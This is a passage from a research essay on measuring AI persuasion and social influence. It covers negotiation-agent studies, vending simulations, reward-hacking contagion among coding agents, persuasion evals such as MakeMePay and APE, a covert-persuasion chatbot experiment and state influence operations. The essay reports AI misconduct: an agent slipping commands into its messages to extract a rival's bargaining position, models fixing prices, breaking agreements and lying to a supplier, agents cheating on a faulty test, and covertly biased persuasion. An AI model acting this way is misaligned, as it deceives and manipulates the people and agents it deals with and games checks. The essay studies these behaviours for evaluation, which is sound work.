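The overall winner was an agent instructed to prepare thoroughly. Before negotiating, it worked out its own priorities, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the top 7% of agents on value created, value claimed and the other side's satisfaction. The agent that claimed the most value did so by slipping commands into its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, but it ranked in the bottom 4% for the other side's satisfaction.

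Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared models rather than instructions. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who then exchanged the goods. The company ran the market four times with the same people and items. In two runs, it randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5, which is close to having the two models trade negotiating positions.

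Opus, the stronger model, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales, after controlling for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. People didn't notice when they had the weaker agent, and they rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically.

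Neither study gave agents much reason to care about their reputation. Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the safety-testing company Andon Labs, does. Models operate competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email one another. In a July 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. After they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus dropped one deal with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week.

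An agreement to fix prices is weak evidence of social skill, since three sellers on the same street all gain from a price floor and need little persuading. Staying in a coalition while cheating on it is harder. Price-fixing and deception haven't increased steadily in newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing than in earlier Claude models, none of their deception, and worse business results. The later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also by Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations and lied to a supplier about a rival's quote.

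### Influence without persuasion

Agents can also change one another's behaviour without negotiating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

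When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

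This is strong evidence that agents influence one another, but not that the cheaters had any social skill. They had only submitted code, which the others found in a file. When Vaid added a chat message from the cheater recommending its approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. The other agents could see from the record that the method worked and, if it was marked as accepted, infer that they were allowed to use it. An evaluator who measured influence by counting followers would rank the cheater highly, even though its recommendation had no apparent effect.

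The honest agents did better. A chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating to 18 of 84. This is closer to persuasion, though the warning may have worked just by pointing out a fact. It was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it.

### Agents that people talked into bad deals

Models that outmanoeuvre each other can still be easy for people to exploit, and the best evidence comes from real shops. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, free crisps and a free tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the employee discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would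 end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, in which the shop mostly stopped losing money. A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The agents were still easy to fool. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, the agent running the shop, without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for that name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius then announced that Mihir himself had won the job. According to Vending Times, when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the system, they got it to give away stock and buy a PlayStation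 and a live fish.

Newer models improved at ordinary trade, but much less at resisting people who wanted to take advantage of them. The improvement may not be due to the models, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions at the same time, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

These stories support the view that models are socially weak, but they are limited tests. Nobody put a human shopkeeper in the same position, with dozens of clever colleagues trying to trick him for months. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the model to be helpful, which made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the weakness is partly a propensity, and a developer could reduce it without improving the model's understanding of people. The models are also older than those in the 2026 simulations, so the stories don't show that Fable 5 or Opus 5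 would give away the stock.

A newer shop could help answer this. *What happens when AI runs a store*, by the newsletter Sources, reports that Andon Labs now has an AI agent called Luna running a store where customers regularly try to bargain for discounts. Andon Labs could switch the model behind Luna every few weeks and compare how much each one gave away.

### Alliances with people

Most of these tests measure influence over other models, which may not react as people do. The tests that involved people have other limits. Cicero played against people, but it was a specialised system from 2022. Vaccaro and colleagues had 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations with their agents. They estimate that a reliable ranking needs at least 100 negotiations per agent, so this was enough to rank about 15 agents. Each negotiation also had only two sides. In Project Deal, the people whose goods were for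 sale took no part in the bargaining.

A direct test would put a model in a group with people. For example, seven members might have to agree on how to spend a shared budget, and one of them would secretly be assigned a plan to promote. That member would be a model in half of the groups and a person in the other half. The evaluator would record how often the group adopted the plan and whether the others chose to work with that member again.

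Such a study costs more than a persuasion experiment because each group of seven produces only one result. If a human member succeeds 50% of the time and a model 60%, the researchers would need about 390 groups with the human and 390 with the model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying the roughly 5,070 participants £12 each for a one-hour session would cost about £61,000. Bringing the same groups back for ten weekly sessions, so that members who break promises have time to face the consequences, would raise the pay to about £610,000.

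## Simulated people and model judges as substitutes for human subjects

Developers often release new models faster than researchers can test them on people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) appeared in April and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August, with Grok 4.5 in between. A two-month persuasion study of each model would have taken about as long as the gaps between them. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) had a second model play the person being persuaded, so running a model through conversations on 600 topics took about ten minutes.

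Some tests would also be wrong to run on people, such as trying to talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group to see how many agree. Even tests on milder topics can cause ethical problems. Kowal and colleagues cite an experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView that raised severe ethical concerns because the researchers hadn't told users about it.

### How the two set-ups work

An evaluator can replace the person being persuaded, the person judging the conversation, or both. To replace the persuadee in the flu vaccination example, she would do the following:

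1. Tell the model being tested to persuade a woman to get vaccinated.
2. Tell a second model to play the woman, who is afraid of needles and rates her willingness at 20 out of 100.
3. Let the two models exchange a fixed number of messages.
4. Record the simulated woman's final rating, or whether she books an appointment.
5. Repeat this several hundred times and average the results.

A model judge labels each message in a finished transcript, for example as manipulative or not. Before relying on the judge's labels, the evaluator should compare a sample of them with people's labels. If she instead asks the judge how persuasive the conversation was, she gets a model's rating of perceived persuasiveness, and even people's ratings of perceived persuasiveness are a poor guide to persuasive effect.

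### Two games from OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports results from two games between models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to manipulate another, the "mark", into paying it. The mark's instructions say that it has just been awarded $100 and should be rational about how to use the money. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each con artist, always with GPT-4o as the mark, and calculated two scores:

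payment rate = conversations with a payment ÷ 1,000

extraction rate = dollars paid ÷ $100,000.

GPT-4.5 had the highest payment rate, 57%, partly because it tended to ask for only $2 or $3. Deep research, OpenAI's system for long research tasks, had the highest extraction rate, 21%. If every payment to GPT-4.5 had been $3, it would have collected an average of 0.57 × $3 = $1.71 per conversation, an extraction rate of 1.7%. Which model looks like the better con artist therefore depends on the score used.

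In MakeMeSay, the manipulator gets a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to make the other model say it first. It might ask how to move forty bottles of wine to a new house. The other model is then told about the game and asked to guess the codeword, and the manipulator wins only if the guess is wrong. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against GPT-4o. Deep research won 24%, a lower rate than GPT-4o's, even though it had extracted the most money in the other game.

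### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Kowal and colleagues, several of whom work at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to measure whether a model will try to persuade at all. Its 600 topics fall into six equal groups, ranging from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and serious violence. The model being tested is told to argue for a statement. A simulated person who starts out doubtful, at 0 to 20 on a 100-point belief scale, replies to it for three rounds. A judge model then labels whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade, and another model identifies refusals.

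| Test | What goes in | What counts | Success or attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay | A con artist and a mark with $100 | Payments and dollars | Success with a model |
| MakeMeSay | A manipulator with a secret codeword, and an unsuspecting partner | Partner says the word and can't identify it | Success with a model |
| APE | A persuader, a doubtful partner and 600 statements | Messages that try to persuade | Attempt |

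### Which tests are still in use

MakeMeSay was the only manipulation test in xAI's April 2026 card. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games and the older Grok 4 won 13%. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because xAI used a version of Grok 3 Mini as the opponent. xAI reasoned that a model that does badly on such a simple test doesn't pose a significant risk from advanced persuasion. But the risk it describes is a model that is superhuman at manipulating people's beliefs, and a player can get an opponent to say "crate" without changing any beliefs. A model could do badly at this game and still argue very well about housing policy. The contents list of the August card for Grok 4.6 includes tests of sycophancy and honesty but none of persuasion.

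OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 system card that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, since real influence operations often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance. FAR.AI was still using *APE* in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute hosts a public collection from which anyone can run all three tests, including *Make Me Pay* and *APE*.

If only one model is named, UK AISI's version of MakeMeSay in the collection uses it by default as manipulator, opponent and judge. This could mislead a careless evaluator, because a new model that was better at both manipulating and noticing manipulation might score the same as its predecessor.

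### Checking the judge

Three researchers on Kowal's team labelled a sample of messages themselves, leaving out refusals because these were too easy. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority 84% of the time. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, so the team also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The result was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 53% of the time. The researchers also sometimes disagreed with one another, so a perfect score wasn't possible. On the most harmful topics, the judge agreed with them 77% of the time.

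The judge was much worse at identifying how strong an attempt was. Kowal and colleagues told a model to persuade at a given intensity and asked the judge to identify that intensity. With 100 levels, the judge did about as well as guessing and chose some numbers, such as 85, far too often. The persuading model may have contributed to this result, because a model told to argue at strength 63 probably writes much the same thing as one told to argue at 70. The team settled for a yes-or-no label.

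The choice of judge and simulated person also affects the score. When five different judges labelled the same GPT-4o conversations on the most harmful topics, they labelled 56% to 65% of opening messages as persuasion attempts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the simulated person, the range was 57% to 74%, and GPT-4o as the persuader refused 19% of the time instead of 28%. By every judge's labels, GPT-4o usually tried to persuade. But a 10-point gap between two models would be weak evidence that they differ if different judges had scored them.

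### Checking simulated people against real ones

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, ran MakeMePay with people as the targets. They mainly wanted to test LLMimic, a tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. Of 274 Americans, 141 did the tutorial and 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Each then did one of three persuasion tasks, including MakeMePay with GPT-4o as the con artist. Among those in the video group who played MakeMePay, 32.4% agreed to pay. Fan and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's 57% and suggest that games between models may overestimate how easily AI persuades people.

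That may be right, but the comparison is loose. Fan and colleagues attribute the 57% to GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI's system card reports it for GPT-4.5, so the two figures come from different con artists as well as different marks. The video group's trust in AI also fell after the video, which could have made them warier. No real money changed hands, though the researchers asked people to act as if it would. Chance is a less likely explanation. If a third of the video group, about 44 people, played MakeMePay, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, and 57% still falls outside that range.

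In the video group, 32.4% of people paid, giving $60.82 on average, so the con artist extracted about $20 per person, or 20% of the $100 maximum. That is almost the same as the best extraction rate in OpenAI's games. The apparent overestimate therefore depends on counting payments and ignoring their size. The similar rates don't show that the simulation was accurate, though, because people give away imaginary money more freely than real money.

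Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared real and simulated people more closely by putting them through the same experiment. The participants were 1,129 real Americans, 1,129 simulated people with those Americans' profiles, and 1,200 simulated people with invented profiles. Everyone read a statement about climate change and plastic or discussed the subject with a chatbot. The messages used one of four strategies: asking people to imagine their future selves, appealing to morality, suggesting concrete actions, or an approach the model chose.

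Both kinds of substitute overstated the effects. On a measure of how much people value green consumption, rescaled to 0–100, real people's scores rose by 1.7 points, simulated people's by 13.9 and synthetic people's by 24.6. Answers about how much single-use plastic they used also changed, by roughly 21 points for simulated people and 17 for synthetic people. Real people's answers hardly changed, as expected, because a short conversation leaves no time to use less plastic.

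The synthetic people also seemed to respond to the strategies in the opposite order from real people. The correlations between the two groups' averages were −0.89 for belief in climate change, −0.91 for support for climate policies and −0.97 for reported behaviour. But each correlation rests on only four strategies. Two unrelated rankings of four items will be exact opposites about 4% of the time (one in 24), and the team looked at several outcomes, which made a chance reversal more likely. Only the correlation for reported behaviour was statistically significant, and real people barely changed that behaviour. The strategies also had very similar effects on real people, so their order in that group may be mostly noise. The study is therefore only weak evidence that substitutes reverse the order, although it is good evidence that they exaggerate.

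### False alarms and misses

Exaggeration alone would be easy to correct. If simulated people always changed their views three times as much as real people, an evaluator could divide by three. Errors in ranking the models are more serious, as these invented results for six models show.

| Model | Effect on real people (points) | Effect on simulated people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 22 |
| B | 5 | 18 |
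| C | 7 | 25 |
| D | 8 | 31 |
| E | 10 | 28 |
| F | 12 | 19 |

Suppose the developer investigates any model that moves simulated people by 20 points or more. It would investigate A, the least persuasive model, and clear F, the most persuasive. Dividing every simulated result by three wouldn't help, because F would still rank fifth.

A model like F could exist if it persuaded people mainly by telling them things they didn't know. Hackenburg and colleagues found that information was central to AI's persuasive effect on people, but the training data of a model playing a simulated person probably already includes most of the facts. Tricks such as the fake administrator's command in Diplomacy could produce the reverse, because they would work on models but hardly ever on people.

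Doudkin and colleagues may have missed an effective tactic in this way. They used 15,000 synthetic conversations to choose four strategies from seven. One of the three they dropped was scientific information, the closest of the seven to the emphasis on facts and evidence that worked so well in Hackenburg's experiments. It might have failed on plastic use, but the study never tested it on real people.

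### Calibrating a substitute

Doudkin and colleagues recommend checking simulations against human data and adjusting them repeatedly. Researchers can check a model judge by having it rank the persuaders from past experiments, as in the test suggested earlier for human evaluators.

A simulated person needs new conversations, because a persuader's second message depends on the reply to its first. The same models should argue about the same issues, under the same instructions, with both real and simulated people. Both groups also need controls who talk about something neutral, since simulated people's answers could drift without any persuasion. The evaluator can then compare the two rankings with Spearman's formula:

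ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. For the six invented models, Σd² = 26, so ρ ≈ 0.26. Without F it would be 0.8, so a check that happened to leave out the one unusual model would have been reassuring.

Ten models would be a reasonable minimum, but even with ten, ρ must be at least about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. At the earlier rate of £2.80 a conversation, 1,000 people for each model and 1,000 shared controls would cost £30,800 in listeners' pay. The evaluator should repeat the test for different tactics, because a substitute that ranks models well could still rank tactics badly.

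The calibration won't last, because new models may persuade in ways the old ones didn't, and developers eventually retire the model that plays the simulated person. With each generation, the evaluator could test two or three new models on people and see whether the substitute predicted the results. She should also repeat this test if the developer has used the same judge or simulated person in training, since the new model may have learned what works on it.

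### Why attempts are worth counting

Kowal and colleagues defend measuring persuasion attempts on the ground that an argument that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable. If one conversation in 10,000 recruited someone to a violent group, a million conversations would produce 100 recruits. An experiment with 1,000 volunteers would probably detect nothing, even if it were ethical to run. On topics like this, a developer doesn't need to know the success rate to decide that its model should refuse.

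Attempts also reveal gaps in safeguards that a developer can close. GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with seriously harmful acts, but tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 of 100 cases. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about its results, and their newer models then made far fewer attempts, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. However, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the most harmful topics, but about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one.

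How often a model attempts persuasion is weak evidence of how well it persuades. Every model in the 2025 test argued for harmless statements whenever told to, regardless of how persuasive it was, and Akbulut and colleagues found that using more manipulative tactics wasn't reliably associated with more success. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal and colleagues reply that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average, and that Google's study had too few data points to tell whether the increase was real.

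APE also measures only whether a model follows an explicit instruction to persuade. A model that refused every such instruction might still pressure a customer when told only to sell more insurance. Akbulut's "plain" AI comes closer to testing this because it was given only a goal, and it still used manipulative tactics in some of its responses.

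## How far laboratory persuasion carries into the world

Even a perfect simulated person could only predict the result of an experiment with real people. Those experiments are limited too, because researchers pay volunteers to discuss a topic with a model for about ten minutes. At home, the same people can close the window or never raise the topic. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models persuade well but argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. Tadepalli points out that any campaign or intelligence agency can already use these models, so if the experiments were a good guide, the effects should be visible by now. On this view, evaluators are right to give persuasion little weight.

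### Getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A laboratory experiment guarantees the first step. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) likewise notes that most research on AI persuasion measures people's attitudes after exposing them to messages without giving them a choice.

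In ordinary use, people seldom give a chatbot the chance to change their vote. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Politics, policy and social issues came up in 5.75% of the conversations. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and only one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

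The share of Claude users who discuss elections with it must be higher than the share of conversations that are about elections. If every conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about an election, someone who had 100 conversations would have a 40% chance of at least one on the subject. In practice, these conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

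### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, who wrote *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for its chance. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

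- 1,422 people used a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary version.
- 632 people also used the ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

The covert version had instructions to mention universal basic income (UBI) at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation was already about a subject like jobs or taxes. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because conversations about money offer many chances to bring it up, so the design favoured the persuader.

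| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% margin for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Median words in sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. The assistant raised UBI in 3.4% of conversations, and people had about 65 conversations each. If the mentions had been spread randomly across conversations, about nine in ten people would have seen one, so some people's conversations must have given the assistant far more chances to raise UBI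 than others' did.

Velez and colleagues stress how rare persuasive conversations are, but by their own figures rarity explains the smaller part of the gap. About 51% of the covert group received an argument for the assigned side. If the assistant had no effect on the rest, its effect on the people it reached was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

still only a fifth of 0.36. Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the weakness of the argument for a factor of about five. A passing remark is much shorter than a debate. People also had time to forget it, whereas those in the open conversation answered the questions straight afterwards. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimate for those reached rose to 0.14, though this group was not a random one. Repetition didn't help noticeably either. The third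 of participants with the most expected openings received more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third and moved no further.

Familiarity and repetition did not make a quietly biased chatbot as persuasive as a survey conversation, at least with this instruction and this issue. Even the upper end of the margin of error for the covert chatbot, 3.7 points, is far below the survey conversation's 16.9. The experiment does not rule out a shift of 2 or 3 points, or show how long one would last, because the team cancelled a later follow-up when the effect turned out so small. A company could also train its model to persuade, which the researchers did not try. On the other hand, the effect could be smaller outside the experiment, since real users aren't paid $4 a week to talk to a chatbot and opinions on a more partisan issue would probably be harder to change.

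### Campaigns, rivals and wary users

Small effects are normal in politics. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in which real campaigns randomly chose whom to contact by post, on the doorstep and in other ways. Their best estimate is that contact has essentially no effect on whether people choose a Republican or a Democrat in a general election. Contact early in a campaign sometimes changed minds, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day.

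Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. They also did better when they ran early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, targeting voters this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. UBI is closer to a ballot measure than to a presidential race, which is another reason to think the covert chatbot had a fairly easy task.

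In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. That is a modest advantage if such advertisements have little effect on elections.

Voters also hear from rival campaigns, unlike participants in most persuasion experiments, who hear only one side. If two parties had equally persuasive models and reached the same people, their efforts would largely cancel out. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the near-zero effects of campaigning in contests where both sides were already spending heavily. Cancelling out also requires equal access to the audience, and a company's rivals can't insert a reply into its chatbot.

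People may also adapt. Users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and to say it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. However, they trusted it about as much as other users did and sent about as many messages, so the only sign of lost business so far is what users said they intended to do. Pushing harder would probably put users off more. When Velez and colleagues had a reward model compare covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, it rated the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs.

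Knowing that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which the label made no difference to persuasion, although most people believed the label. Orchinik and Rand's warning about AI's motives did reduce opinion change. If people adapt, it may be by learning to ask what the chatbot's owner wants.

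### How far two covert operations spread

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI rates the spread of such operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, where 1 means the activity stayed on one platform and did not catch on. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above 2. Newstop Africa, a supposed news outlet, had 172 followers on X in August 2025, and OpenAI found no post from the outlet with more than four retweets.

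The two new operations reached further:

| Operation | Method | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | A front research centre in Latin America, forged documents and fake audio | Stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, fact-checks and official denials | 5 |
| Iranian, articles | Seven invented journalists who pitched to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Iranian, comments | Batches of AI-written posts on social media | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

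One of the Russian fakes was an audio clip in which a supposed water company employee said that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the government had to deny it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets that carried the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

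These ratings measure how far a story spread, and nobody knows how many opinions it changed. The model's skill at persuasion also contributed little to the Russian operation's success. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and they claimed credit for events they played no part in. Much of the front centre's published work came from local employees who apparently did not know who they were working for.

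The Iranian operation allows a rough comparison, since the same people used the same model to write both comments and articles. The comments had to attract an audience on their own and mostly failed, while the articles ran in outlets that already had audiences. Bot Mutiny adds that, across 30 operations, OpenAI sees that those that got material into real news media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This supports the view that access to an audience matters more than eloquence, though OpenAI can only count the operations it catches.

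### A reach calculation

A simple product shows how much each part of the problem matters:

opinions changed = people reached × share who engage × effect × share of effect remaining.

Suppose a million voters use a chatbot that argues for a ballot measure whenever someone asks about it. Assume that 2% have a proper conversation about the measure, that this raises support among them by 10 percentage points, and that a third of the effect remains on voting day. The chatbot then gains

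1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × ⅓ ≈ 667 supporters.

Doubling any of the four terms doubles the result. They differ in how widely they could plausibly vary:

| Term | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who engage | 0.5% | 50% | 100 |
| Effect of a conversation | 5 points | 20 points | 4 |
| Share of effect remaining | 14% | 42% | 3 |

The low figure for engagement is roughly the share of Claude conversations that are about elections, and the high one is the share of the covert group that received an argument. The other ranges come from the experiments with people, including the follow-ups after one month and 5 to 10 months. A model twice as persuasive would gain 1,333 supporters instead of 667, but getting half of the users to engage would gain about 16,700. The number of people reached varies even more for an operation without its own chatbot. An outlet with 2 million followers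 has more than 11,000 times as many as Newstop Africa had.

So engagement matters most, and an evaluator who measures only the effect of a conversation is measuring one of the less uncertain factors. The factors also depend on one another. Velez's covert assistant reached half of its users by saying very little to each, and its estimated effect was 1 percentage point across the whole group. Among a million voters, that would be 10,000 supporters, compared with 667 from the far more persuasive conversation that hardly anyone has.

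### When a small shift is enough

Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. If a ballot measure were about to lose by 10,000 votes out of a million, just over 5,000 people changing sides would pass it, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes.

The example overstates the chatbot's reach because it assumes that every voter uses the same one. If a quarter did, a 1-point effect would move 2,500 votes and could overturn only a margin below 5,000, or half a percentage point. The uncertainty range for the 1-point estimate includes zero. A company would also risk exposure, because covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, and an outside auditor could find it by regularly asking the same questions.

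Unlike leaflets, chatbots have the advantage that people come to them with questions. An earlier pilot by Velez and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They paid 4,423 users to discuss social media and mental health with an assistant, which was randomly assigned either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The biased assistant moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on UBI. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks, and to 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer significant. A company would therefore probably influence its users more by slanting its answers to their questions than by changing the subject. Its influence would grow if people began asking chatbots about politics more often.

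Other harms don't need a mass audience. The Iranian operation mainly needed editors at about a dozen outlets to accept its articles, and perhaps not even all of those, since one outlet was a community section that staff don't review before publication. A fraudster may need only one employee who can approve a payment. If a persuader has a 5% chance with each of 50 such people, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

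1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

An experiment that reported the average would record a 5% success rate, which would look like failure. The few people who matter could also include those who oversee AI systems.

A modest advantage in persuasion can also compound when a plan needs several people. A "slightly superhuman" persuader might simply be a likeable assistant that a few talented people trust and that gets them to work together. If a plan needs five people to agree and each independently does so with probability 0.6, it succeeds 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. Raising each probability to 0.7 more than doubles the chance of success, to 17%.

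Both calculations assume that people never talk to one another. But an employee who spots a fraud may warn the whole office, which makes everyone else harder to fool. People in powerful positions usually have years of practice dealing with lobbyists and flatterers, and institutions require second signatures in case one person is deceived. These defences probably work better against a single trick than against an assistant that has given good advice for a year.

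The two sides disagree less about today's models than about the next ones. Linch thinks current models probably don't persuade better than professionals do outside the laboratory. But in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders and that persuasion is among the most important capabilities to worry about. Both positions can be right, and an evaluator who accepts them would still need tests sensitive enough to detect such an improvement.

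### Measurements that would separate the two cases

More field experiments would help most, but they are expensive. With 2,566 people, the standard error of Velez's ballot-measure estimate was 1.36 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point, it would have to be about 0.36, which requires

2,566 × (1.36 ÷ 0.36)² ≈ 37,000 people.

Paying the participants $42 each for eight weeks of conversations and the final survey would cost about $1.55 million. A large developer could afford this. It could also measure the most uncertain term much more cheaply by counting how often its users raise each political topic and how many users do so.

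Researchers should also assign repeated contact at random. In Velez's experiment, the people who encountered more arguments were those who talked more about money, which confounded the comparison between heavy and light exposure. A better design would randomly assign people to one, four or eight full conversations on the same issue over two months and follow them for another six. If the effects built up, most experiments would understate the risk because they use single conversations. The sceptics would have a much stronger case if the eighth conversation added nothing. Half of the participants could also talk to a second model that argues the other side, to test whether the effects of competing models cancel out.

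Behaviour should be studied in the same way, because people can say yes in a survey without following through. The donation experiment measured behaviour, but with only one conversation per person. Velez and colleagues recruited participants from state voter files, which record who voted but not how they voted. With participants' consent, researchers could use these files to test whether months of encouragement from an assistant raise turnout, without relying on self-reports.

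Average effects on the general public can't settle whether AI can persuade a few well-placed people. To test this, researchers could ask several hundred editors to agree in advance to receive some test pitches during the year, then send each editor some written by AI and some by professional publicists. The researchers would report how many editors accepted at least one false story, and whether editors who caught one warned anyone else.

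## How safety frameworks decide whether persuasion counts as dangerous

Suppose a developer's researchers find that a new model moves opinion on a ballot measure by 13 points, more than any person they tested. Whether this delays the launch depends on whether the company's safety framework sets a threshold for persuasion. OpenAI has had frameworks both with and without such a threshold.

### OpenAI's four levels

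OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), autonomous models, and persuasion. OpenAI (2023) reasoned that strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes so much human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore defined the first three levels by comparison with human persuasion:

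- Low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
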